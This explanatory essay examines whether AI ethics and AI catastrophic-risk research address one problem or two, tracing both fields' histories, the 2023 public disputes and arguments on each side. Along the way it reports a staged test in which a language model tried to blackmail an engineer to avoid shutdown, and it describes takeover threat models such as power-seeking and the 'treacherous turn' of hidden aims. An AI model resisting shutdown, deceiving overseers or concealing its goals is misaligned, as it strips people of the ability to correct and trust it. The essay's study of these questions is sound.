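# AI ethics and AI catastrophic-risk research: one problem or two?

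## The two fields and what "one problem" could mean

Research on what can go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI) falls largely into two communities. AI ethics studies fairness, accountability, transparency and social harm in AI systems, mostly ones that people already use. Catastrophic-risk research, which most of its practitioners call "AI safety", studies how to prevent very large or irreversible harm from advanced AI. Members of both want the technology to benefit society, and some people work in both, but the two communities have argued for years about whether they are working on the same problem. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just joined OpenAI to work on AI safety, said that until recently he had thought the two names meant more or less the same thing, but had since learned that the communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled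 relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, finds this description exaggerated, though less so than one might wish.

Three terms recur in this debate. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or society intend. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) objects that the word hides hard choices, since what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want and what is good for them can all differ. Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals by taking sequences of actions with little human supervision. A system that plans, writes code and spends money for a week to reach a goal has much more agency than one that answers a single question. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

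### What each community studies

AI ethics deals mainly with harms that AI systems already cause. Häggström's list includes bias and its effect on social justice, deepfakes and misinformation, intellectual property, privacy, and the energy that AI systems consume. The field has roots in work on algorithmic bias, and Bristow and colleagues also trace it to machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies (the social study of how science and technology come about). Since 2018 it has had two conferences of its own, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). FAccT is a computer science conference with "a cross-disciplinary focus", according to *Thought Provoking Research on Societal Impacts of AI* (2023), a notice from ACM, the professional society that runs it.

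Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented *Gender Shades* (2018), a founding work of the field, at the first FAccT meeting. They tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, and compared accuracy by skin colour and gender together, because a program can do tolerably well on women overall and on dark-skinned people overall and still fail dark-skinned women. They found this pattern, with the worst program misclassifying about a third of dark-skinned women, while every program misclassified fewer than 1% of light-skinned men. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis on evaluating AI systems, counts *Gender Shades* among the early studies that made clear that measurement failures could lead to real harm.

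Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces catastrophic-risk research to the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list whose members hoped to speed up the arrival of superhuman machines. One member, Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to fear such machines after failing to find a satisfactory way to make one benevolent, and the discussion moved to LessWrong, an online forum that grew out of his blog. Another, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which set out the field's central argument. As Häggström summarises it, almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence, so a very capable machine need not care about human welfare. Almost any goal also gives the machine reasons to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help it achieve that goal. The result could be loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems.

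Dario Amodei and colleagues brought the subject closer to ordinary engineering in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They wrote about accidents, using a cleaning robot as their example. The robot might knock over a vase because it is in the way, or cover up a mess because it is rewarded when it sees no mess.

Work of this kind appears in more scattered places than work in AI ethics: at general machine-learning conferences, in papers from company laboratories and on forums such as LessWrong. Much of the money has come from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do the most good. According to Justen, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker in that network that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, has put more than $530 million into risks from advanced AI since 2016. (Justen discloses that the same grantmaker funds the journalism centre where Justen works.)

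The term "AI safety" is disputed. Bristow and colleagues point out that reserving "safety" for extinction risk implies that discrimination in policing, for example, is not a safety issue for the people it harms. Some philosophers want the term to cover all research that aims to reduce harm from AI.

### How the quarrel became public

The argument reached newspapers in the spring of 2023. On 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and Elon Musk. The institute has since counted 31,810 signatures.

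The letter mixed the concerns of both fields. Its signatories worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as "loss of control of our civilization". They wanted watermarks for synthetic media, independent audits, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for technical safety research. In their first footnote, they cited both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a FAccT paper in which Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticised the race to build ever larger language models.

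Those four objected within days. They accepted some of the proposals, such as watermarking, which they had made themselves in 2021, but wrote that these "are overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), they argued that the harms are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell put it more personally in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The research institute Data & Society sided with DAIR. In *AI Harms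 Are Already Here* (2023), its staff asked for binding regulation grounded in people's rights and an end to industry self-regulation.

The second round began on 30 May with a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signers in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers also called it crucial to address the harms that people around the world already experience. But because company heads had signed a warning about their own products, critics could suspect their motives. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular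 Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, and argued that talk of hypothetical risks distracts the public and regulators from concrete harms.

AI ethics scholars then issued their own statement during the June FAccT conference in Chicago, writing that their research had "long anticipated harmful impacts of AI systems of all levels of complexity and capability" and that policymakers already had tools to use. Gebru and Buolamwini signed, as did five of the pause letter's prominent signatories: Andrew Critch, Vincent Conitzer, Zachary Kenton, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Roman Yampolskiy. These five were a small share of the more than 250 who signed, and most are better known for work on advanced AI than on fairness, so the overlap was mainly advanced-AI researchers supporting the ethics statement, not the reverse. Still, they evidently saw no contradiction between the two texts.

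### The camps in 2026

Nobody paused after the letter. When the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal in 2025, this one for a prohibition on superintelligence, The Decoder judged that the first had not changed the industry's pace. The two communities have changed, though, and the simple picture of two camps is less accurate than it was.

Justen, writing around the start of 2026, describes an AI safety camp that has grown well beyond LessWrong and Open Philanthropy, and whose members now worry about job loss, child safety and the concentration of power in companies as well as extinction. Some members see Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 over safety concerns, as the cautious developer that may set a better standard, while others see it as one more firm in the AI race. The "Ethics & Bias" camp, in Justen's account, has merged into a broader left-leaning coalition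 that opposes AI in its present form and has added water use, copyright and the effect on critical thinking to its older concerns. Justen nicknames it "Bluesky AI", after the social network. Two more camps are on the American right: a "Tech Right" that wants faster development and little regulation, and a part of Donald Trump's base that distrusts the technology companies.

On this account, the two fields' worries have become more alike, but their social worlds have not moved closer together. The Future of Life Institute's publications also suggest that the worries have converged. Its March 2026 "Pro-Human AI Declaration" opens with the danger that companies will replace people and concentrate power "in unaccountable institutions", language that DAIR's staff could have written in 2023. Johnson, who worked with Google's ethical AI team, thinks the two fields differ in more than their topics.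 In Johnson's view, engineers tend to treat the mind as a kind of computation and so find signs of thought in a machine's output, whereas many AI ethics scholars look at how people and institutions give that output its meaning. If so, the two sides could study the same system and disagree about what they saw.

### Four meanings of "one problem"

The claim that the two fields face one problem can be a claim about causes. Bristow and colleagues list competitive pressure and limited accountability among the root causes that worry both communities. If they are right, a biased welfare algorithm and an AI agent that escapes its operators' control would arise from the same conditions.

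The claim can also mean that the same laws, audits or technical methods would reduce both kinds of harm. Watermarking is a small example, since in 2023 the *Stochastic Parrots* authors and the pause letter's signatories both wanted it, though they disagreed sharply about the main danger.

It can also be about the field, meaning whether the same people do the work, in the same venues and teams and with the same funders. This is the easiest of the four to measure, and several bibliometric studies have tried, by mapping who writes with whom and who cites whom.

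Last, it can be about moral priority, meaning which harm deserves attention and money first. Hinton, whom Häggström quotes, considers the replacement of humans by a smarter intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but he also calls for urgent action on bias. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the communities disagree here because their values differ. Catastrophic-risk researchers lean towards utilitarianism, which adds up the interests of everyone, including future generations. AI ethics scholars lean towards views that give extra weight to the worst off, or to equality.

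One of these claims can be true while another is false, as medicine shows. If strep throat goes untreated, the same bacterium can set off rheumatic fever and scar the heart valves. Antibiotics cure the throat infection but can't repair a scarred valve, which may need surgery. Given early, though, they also prevent the heart disease, so two harms with separate cures can share a prevention. Cholera and rotavirus infection have different causes, a bacterium and a virus, but doctors treat both with the same cheap solution of salt and sugar. Cardiologists and throat specialists attend different conferences, and a health minister may put either disease first, but neither fact changes the biology.

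### When a difference matters

People who hold that the problems are separate usually point to some difference between the harms, for example that one is already happening or that the other could kill everyone. Since any two harms differ in some way, a useful test is to count a difference as evidence of separate problems only if it changes the cause, the remedy or the way research must be done.

Suppose two bridges are built from the same bad steel, and one has already cracked while the other will crack in ten years. Engineers have one problem, because the cause and the repair are the same. Now suppose the second bridge is the only way off an island and could fail without a warning crack. The steel is the same, but engineers can no longer learn by watching the bridge deteriorate. They have to rely on scale models and calculation, which is a different way of doing research. So a difference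 in date or severity can matter, but only if it changes something else, such as how the problem can be studied.

The test deliberately leaves out two of the four meanings. Separate conferences may only reflect where people happened to train, and a ranking of priorities expresses how much each harm matters, not what kind of harm it is. Scale also matters, because every harm has its own remedy if examined closely enough. AI ethics already includes topics as different as carbon emissions and face classification, and biased decisions may have more in common with a misaligned agent than with a data centre's electricity bill. Separatists therefore need to show that causes and remedies change roughly at the border between the two communities, not just that some present harm differs in cause or remedy from some future catastrophe.

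Bristow and colleagues think that a root difference between the camps is how likely each considers AI that nobody can control. Catastrophic-risk researchers mostly expect that people will eventually be able to build it, while AI ethics scholars mostly put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. The test does not cover this disagreement, because someone who is sure that such AI cannot happen sees no second problem to compare with the first.

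## The case for separation made by catastrophic-risk researchers

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Paul Christiano published a short post arguing that AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. It is one of the plainest statements of a view that many catastrophic-risk researchers hold in some version. Christiano had run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI before moving to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) (Filan, 2021). He had also helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI used this method to make ChatGPT, so Christiano was seeing companies use a technique from his own field to shape how a chatbot behaves.

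He defined alignment as the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designer wants. He wrote that people can care about this problem for many reasons, but his main reason was that without alignment AI could well cause "an irreversible catastrophe like human extinction". His own estimate of the total risk was around 10–20%, which he called "high enough to obsess over", though he did not argue for that estimate in the post.

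ChatGPT made up facts and defended them when users challenged it. Christiano counted this as misalignment because its designers did not want it. He thought work on such faults could give alignment research something real to experiment on. He was most interested in training systems to be honest, which he expected to become harder and more important once they have information that people cannot check. On this view, chatbots are useful for practising alignment, but improving them is not the reason for doing it.

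Companies were using alignment methods to make "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", and Christiano worried that people who found those systems irritating might conclude that alignment meant nothing more. One reader replied by asking whether anyone still cared about extinction, or whether alignment was now about making sure ChatGPT didn't oppose abortion. Christiano separated the ability to steer a system from the choice of where to steer it. If alignment research succeeds, developers can decide whether their systems write sexual content or comment on politics, customers can choose among the systems, and legislators can set limits. As an alignment researcher, he took no side on those decisions. The only decision he wanted to press on developers was not to deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone.

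Some readers doubted that the two could be kept apart. One said that AI developers did not share the reader's values, so a perfectly aligned system would serve somebody else. Another asked why anyone should work on a kind of alignment that might concentrate power in a few hands. Christiano replied that people who dislike what AI does for their political opponents should push back on AI development rather than hope that nobody will be able to control AI.

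### Four premises

Christiano's post contains the conclusion but little of the argument. Other researchers have supplied the rest, which reduces to four premises: the catastrophe would come from systems that don't exist yet, it could be irreversible, the systems would resist correction, and researchers cannot study the catastrophe by trial and error.

In 2020 Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, stated the premise about future systems, that people might build autonomous agents much more intelligent than humans, with goals that conflict with ours (quoted in Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025, *What Is AI Safety?*). When a reader asked Christiano how he would judge GPT-4, he proposed testing whether the model could take over if it tried, then asking whether its training might lead it to try. He thought GPT-4 was harmless in this respect mainly because it wasn't capable enough.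 If a model might be both able and inclined to take over, he would make its developer explain why it was safe. Systems that don't exist yet may still be built soon. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

Nick Bostrom is the best-known proponent of the irreversibility premise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on his definition of existential risk, puts algorithmic bias in hiring and lending among individual and local risks. Catastrophic risks threaten very large populations but allow recovery, while existential risks rule it out because they would kill everyone or permanently limit the survivors' prospects, for example under a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

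Geoffrey Hinton accepts the premise that AI systems could act against attempts to correct them. Much like Bostrom, he argues that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gain power and keep itself running. In a May 2023 television interview with Bennett and Cuevas, he compared these subgoals to the taxi a traveller needs to reach the airport. In July 2025, he gave the example of a language model that tried to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off (Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2025). Anthropic had staged that scene as a test, and the engineer was fictional. Häggström singles out the further danger that a system could hide its real aims until it is strong enough to overpower people, which Bostrom named the "treacherous turn".

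The premise about trial and error has milder and stronger versions. Christiano said that ARC took a very theoretical approach because it might be hard to study the problems it cared about until shortly before they became catastrophic. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) summarises Eliezer Yudkowsky's much stronger version as the claim that any superintelligence people derive from current methods will escape their control and lead to human extinction. If so, people would have no chance to learn from the first failure.

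The premises support one another. Researchers can't test a system that does not exist, and they can't learn from a disaster that leaves nobody alive. The remaining option is to build the system and test it before release, but that fails if the system behaves well only while people are watching. AI ethics scholars, by contrast, can test systems already in use. Buolamwini and Gebru could run photographs through a commercial face classifier, publish its error rates and see whether the company's next version did better. The argument is therefore mostly about research methods. It doesn't depend on the two kinds of harm having different causes, and Christiano's remarks on ChatGPT suggest he thinks they partly share one.

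### Hinton's comparison with bias

Hinton has compared extinction and bias more directly than anyone else in this group. In a 2023 remark to Rolling Stone, he ranked the threat from smarter machines above bias, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström points out that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres left out those last 14 words when they quoted the sentence in a 2024 paper, which makes Hinton look much more dismissive than he was.

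Hinton had been blunter earlier that year, when a CNN interviewer asked him about Gebru's criticism of large language models. He replied that her concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over, according to a critical opinion piece in West Hawaii Today (2023). Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's AI ethics team, was angry that he had not spoken out after Google pushed Gebru out in 2020. She told Fortune (2023) that he was privileged to be able to skip past present harms, which was similar to her objection to the pause letter.

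Hinton also says that the harms differ in kind, not just in seriousness. A difference in seriousness alone would not make them separate problems. In The Singju Post's transcript of a June 2025 podcast, he distinguishes "two completely different kinds of risk". One comes from people misusing AI, which in his view covers most of the risks and all of the short-term ones. The other comes from AI that becomes very smart and decides it doesn't need us. Bias does not fit either kind well, because a hiring program can discriminate without being misused or being anywhere near superintelligent. Hinton's two kinds therefore leave out much of what AI ethics studies.

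Hinton's better argument is that countries could work together to prevent a machine takeover. He told Bennett and Cuevas that a takeover threatens the Chinese, the Americans and the Europeans alike, as global nuclear war did, and that rival states cooperated to make nuclear war less likely. He gave the possibility of similar cooperation as one reason for raising this risk in particular. States have much less reason to cooperate over fake news or cyberattacks, which they use against each other. If Hinton is right, a treaty could be a realistic remedy for loss of control but a poor one for many present harms.

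However, he doesn't keep all the remedies separate. Fortune (2025) reports that he also wants the public to press governments for more regulation, complains that big companies are lobbying for less, and worries about AI that helps criminals work out people's passwords.

### From a different danger to a separate field

Even if all four premises are true, catastrophic-risk research may not need its own field. Cancer researchers study many diseases that behave quite differently, yet they share journals and hospitals. Catastrophic-risk researchers make three further arguments for separation, about judging research, protecting neglected work and naming it clearly.

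Christiano made the argument about judging in a reply to Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who had defended closer ties with near-term work. His example was mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to notice when a model produces an ordinary-looking answer by an unusual internal route. Suppose a reviewer took this for a way of preventing self-driving car crashes. That reviewer ought to ask why the researchers weren't simply finding out which failures cause the most crashes and fixing those. The criticism would be correct for cars and would miss the purpose of the work, and a researcher who tried to satisfy the reviewer would end up with a worse project. (Casper thought that good tools for finding hidden faults should help with cars too, which is a question about methods.)

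This is a good reason to choose reviewers with care, but a weaker reason for a separate field, because it applies mainly to theoretical work. Christiano said that a reviewer could more plausibly judge adversarial testing, in which researchers search for inputs that make a model fail, by its value for present systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further, observing that most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models, and that research on robustness or interpretability (working out how a model computes its outputs) is not deeply tied to harms of any particular size.

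The neglect argument comes from effective altruism, whose members commonly compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, meaning how few people already work on a cause. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, Hinton advises young researchers to compare how many people are making AI better with how many are preventing it from getting out of control, and to consider where they could have the most impact. He applies the same reasoning to his own speeches. He told Bennett and Cuevas that many other people already talk about bias and discrimination. He later told Zhao (2025) that misuse risks are more urgent, but that he sees his mission as warning people about AI that no longer needs them.

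A count from November 2026 gives this argument some support. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified the harms that 2,182 AI safety papers address and found that only 28 papers, or 1.3%, dealt with catastrophic risk. The true share of work motivated by catastrophic risk is probably larger, because 37% of the papers named no harm at all, and a researcher who fears extinction can publish a paper on interpretability without mentioning it. Still, the figure is very low for a field that outsiders often describe as obsessed with the end of the world. The researchers drew a different lesson. They found that none of the papers named Black communities, and they fear that AI safety's narrow idea of harm will become the default for all AI evaluation as the field overtakes AI ethics in mainstream venues. A case for neglect can therefore be made for other subjects too. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder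 of effective altruism, makes a similar point in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most mental tasks). He argues that the problems AGI raises beyond alignment and engineered pandemics are, taken together, at least as important, and that some are highly neglected.

The argument for a clear label is about honesty towards funders and allies. Christiano worried that if people thought he was working on car safety, some would support him for reasons he regarded as "kind of dishonest". *AI alignment topics*, his undated call for research proposals, offered money for work on existential risk from AI irreversibly and unintentionally changing society's course, "rather than causing short-term problems". It also excluded cases where AI makes some other dangerous technology worse, however severe the harm. An engineered plague that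 AI helped to create would fall outside the call even if it killed as many people as a takeover.

But the meanings of labels tend to change. A long-time member of the community recounts in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that researchers adopted "AI safety" around 2015, partly to make worries about extinction respectable by grouping them with topics such as self-driving car crashes. As the term widened, people who meant extinction moved to "alignment", which by 2021 was the more specific word. Only a year later, Christiano was defending that word. Researchers can still use a narrow label for their own work and support other people's. Andrew Critch, who writes of "existential safety" to make the aim unmistakable, also signed the AI ethics scholars' statement at the 2023 FAccT conference.

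### The narrow view in 2025 and 2026

Some people now defend the narrow focus as a political strategy. Gabriel Alfour, who designed a ControlAI campaign to prevent extinction from superintelligence, argues in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that most policymakers and members of the public have never heard of extinction risk or of what it would take to prevent it. In Alfour's view, most AI policy organisations act as if the hard part were persuasion, and so they worry about seeming respectable. This extends Christiano's argument for a clear label from research grants to politics, though Christiano's concern was that funders would misunderstand a vague label.

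Warnings from inside the companies have become blunter as well. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Franzen, who reports both statements, disagrees with the emphasis and is much more worried about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people. A forecast like Hubinger's, if correct, is a strong reason to work urgently on preventing extinction, but that work could be done within a broad field as well as a separate one.

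### The gatekeeping objection

Harding and Kirk-Giannini have made the most detailed case against the view that AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems, which they call the Catastrophic Conception. They propose instead the Safety Conception, under which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask readers to imagine two papers that report similar experiments on a present-day model. Under the Catastrophic Conception, such experiments count as safety research only if somebody adds that the lessons will carry over to future, more dangerous systems. In practice, the researchers who add this already believe in the catastrophe, so one paper counts as safety research and the other doesn't, although both found the same thing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping. They expect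 it to make the field worse at reducing harm, partly because governments that ask "AI safety" experts for advice will hear from fewer kinds of expert. They also warn that a developer could talk constantly about far-off disasters while resisting regulation of what it sells today.

Others have noticed similar drawbacks. A 2025 paper from the University of Edinburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, whose abstract Longterm Wiki reproduces, warns that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude people who are committed to safety for other reasons. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of its strengths too. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, also in Transformer, argues that a technical community focused on existential risk sounded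 the alarm before it had built a coalition that could turn public anger into political action.

Christiano would reply that he isn't gatekeeping. He told Casper that some near-term applications of alignment are plausible top priorities for people who want to do good, and that he wanted to help those who work on them. He asked only that people judge his own work by its actual purpose. That answers the charge against him, but in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's example, the second paper's authors still lose money and influence if funders and governments also use the narrow definition.

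The other reply is that catastrophic-risk research would lose its priority in a broad field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority. They say it will win in fair competition if it reduces harm better than other work, but they suspect that it doesn't, in which case it ought to lose. But they also say that work on existing systems is much easier to assess, which weakens their answer. A judge who can measure one project's benefit but has to guess at another's will tend to prefer the first, even when the second is worth more. A judge who puts the chance of uncontrollable AI near zero will give research on it almost no value, however good it is.

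Specialist reviewers inside shared conferences and funding bodies would solve part of this problem and give Christiano the informed judges he asked for, without shutting AI ethics scholars out of policy discussions. Money is harder to share, because a fund reserved for catastrophic risk gives that work the automatic priority that Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject. Whether such a fund is justified depends on how badly a mixed panel would misjudge the research.

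## The case for separation made by AI ethics scholars

Paul Christiano wants alignment to be a separate field because he thinks the danger it addresses needs its own methods and judges. Many AI ethics scholars also want to keep AI ethics and catastrophic-risk research apart, but because they doubt that this danger is real. Some add that their subject is justice rather than safety. Many also fear that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from present harms. Researchers have tried to test this "distraction claim" with experiments.

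### Two histories

In July 2023 Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a coauthor of *Stochastic Parrots*, published *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical* after two journalists asked her about the "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. In the opening paragraph, which OODA Loop reprinted, she pointed out that people who use the word imply that the two sides were once a whole.

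The history supports the case for separation, because neither field broke away from the other. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) traces the worry about automated decisions to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described how software blurs responsibility, because many people help make it, licences disclaim liability, users accept bugs as normal, and the computer is easy to blame. Catastrophic-risk research grew out of a 1990s mailing list of people who wanted superhuman machines.

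But separate histories show only that there are two fields, not that there are two problems. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently worked out the same theory of natural selection. The border between the fields also depends partly on who draws it. *Whose Safety?* sorted machine-learning papers by subject and counted work on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. The paper acknowledges that this makes "race research is classified as ethics" partly true by construction, so it also uses measures that don't depend on the label, such as where researchers publish work on race. It took its narrow definition of safety from the leading AI developers' frameworks. The broader definition in the *International AI Safety Report* includes systemic risks and would have put the border elsewhere.

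### Doubts about the danger itself

In her 2026 article, Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies. Programs that predict protein shapes, play Go, translate or match faces are separate systems, she writes, and salespeople lump them together so that a fluent chatbot lends credibility to the rest. She calls this a parlour trick. It works because people make sense of language by imagining the mind of whoever produced it, even when a machine did. Weizenbaum saw this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a simple program that turned a user's statements back into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

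If Bender is right, there is no single thing called AI that could grow into a superintelligence. A rogue AI would then be an imaginary problem, unrelated to real ones such as a biased welfare algorithm.

Bender's point about separate systems applies better to protein and Go programs than to today's language models, since one such model can translate, transcribe speech and write software. She answers that high scores on a finite set of test questions don't show that a system can reason, unless somebody can explain how it gets the answers. That is a fair warning about many tests, but it has less force when anyone can check the output directly, for example by running a program. The argument for catastrophic risk also doesn't depend on machines understanding anything. A system that reliably finds ways to reach its goals could be dangerous even if Bender is right that there is no mind behind its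 words.

Gebru and Torres attack the motives for building artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, they attribute many companies' pursuit of AGI to a family of movements they call TESCREAL, for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority). They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters ranked people by supposed intelligence. Gebru and Torres argue that the same prejudices survive among people who build AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, its web page about the paper, DAIR mocks chief executives who promise that AGI will bring utopia "any day now".

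In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan doubts that the label explains much. Gebru and Torres apply it both to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and to the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. Häggström complains that Gebru and Torres spend page after page linking the movements under this label to discredited ideas, but grants that they have noticed something real. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 extinction statement and kept racing one another.

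The origins of a belief can explain why people hold it, but they can't show that it is false. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about every ancestor of the AI safety movement, a superintelligence might still kill everyone. Their history does support suspicion of warnings from people who profit from AI. They propose that researchers stop trying to build an all-knowing system, which Yudkowsky would presumably welcome, and work instead on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

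### The Noema essay

In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue more directly against the danger. They are mostly AI researchers, not ethics scholars, and one is a vice president at Google. They accept that flawed AI could kill millions of people, for instance inside a nuclear launch system, but think it very unlikely that a superintelligence would turn on humanity and wipe it out.

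Their argument starts from biology. Species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming them, or by changing the environment. They say none of these fits AI. People supply AI with its electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligence would want to keep them alive, much as people need the plants that make oxygen. It could do without people only if mining, shipping, chip-making and power generation all ran without human labour. Each step towards such an economy would be a "checkpoint", where people could notice the danger and intervene. Nor could an AI kill people in large numbers unless somebody gave it control of highly destructive weapons, and giving it that control would be dangerous even if the AI were stupid.

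The argument depends on people recognising a checkpoint when they reach it and being willing to stop there. Häggström points out that an AI without robots could get humans to act for it through deception and persuasion. Richards and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that the best defence is to fight the scams and misinformation people already produce with AI. That would do some good, but teaching people to spot phishing emails seems a weak defence against an AI much cleverer than they are. In 2023, Richards and colleagues also expected robotics to keep advancing far more slowly than software. Anyone who relies on the checkpoints now has to say which of them the industry has already passed.

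They also compare concern about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. If an outcome is infinitely bad, any probability above zero is enough for it to outweigh everything else. This is a good objection to someone who thinks the chance of extinction is tiny, but Christiano and Hubinger put the risk at around 10% or more. These estimates may be badly wrong, but a critic has to show that, because a 10% risk would deserve attention even if the stakes were finite. Häggström now avoids arguments about future generations in public debate for a similar reason. He thinks it is simpler to say that everyone alive today is at risk.

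Richards and colleagues support some research on existential risk and object only to making it a global priority. They also expect work on present harms to help prevent long-term ones. Their essay therefore gives little support to the claim that the problems are separate, even though critics of AI safety share their doubts.

### What the critics say now, and who has answered whom

Bender has not changed her mind as the models have improved. In her 2026 article, she repeats the TESCREAL argument with approval and writes that no technology sold as AI lives up to the "fantastical but ill-defined" claims made for it. Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the existential threat of AI, with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute among the speakers. In a May episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) described the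 panel as the latest stop in his "descent into doomerism". Gebru gave an interview for AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), a series meant to challenge the dominant narratives about AI before that year's summit in India.

Häggström's main complaint is that such critics rarely answer the arguments. He sets out the case for existential risk in three claims: people can build a machine far better than any human at whatever taking over the world requires, they can do it fairly soon, and its goals may differ from theirs unless they take great care. He supports the first claim by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence through crude trial and error, and so is unlikely to have hit on the best possible design. AI ethics scholars who think the risk negligible should be able to say which claim fails, but he finds that they dismiss the whole idea instead. Meredith Whittaker called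 it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not the Margaret Mitchell of *Stochastic Parrots*) called it "just science fiction". Häggström replies that a moon landing was also science fiction in 1920.

He then speculates about why critics dismiss the risk. They may have repeated the Terminator joke until they believed it, or scholars who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may find it hard to fit a disaster that kills everyone alike into that view. He admits that this is the most speculative part of his essay. It has the same weakness as the TESCREAL paper, because explaining why his opponents believe something doesn't show that they are wrong.

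Some critics do answer the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Richards and colleagues dispute the path from superintelligence to extinction, and Bender denies that current research is on the way to a thinking machine. She also objects to placing the burden of proof on sceptics. John McCarthy and his colleagues, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Bender complains that by calling this a conjecture they avoided having to support it, and that the field has built on it ever since.

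That position was strong when the evidence was mostly thought experiments. It weakens as machines do more of what sceptics expected them not to do, and as researchers observe models deceiving people in tests, even staged ones. The critics could still be right that a very capable system will never become one that nobody can stop. But that is now a specific claim about engineering and institutions, and they would need to argue for it as such.

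### Justice and harm

Suppose a welfare office uses an algorithm that decides every claim and payment correctly, but no elected body approved the system, nobody can find out how it works, and there is no appeal. It is hard to name anyone the system has harmed, yet many people would say the office is treating its clients wrongly.

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar studies automated systems that some people use to exercise power over others, by determining what those others may know, what they may have and what their options will be. He doesn't think such power is always bad, but he argues that good results aren't enough to justify it, and that the right people must also hold it and use it through proper procedures.

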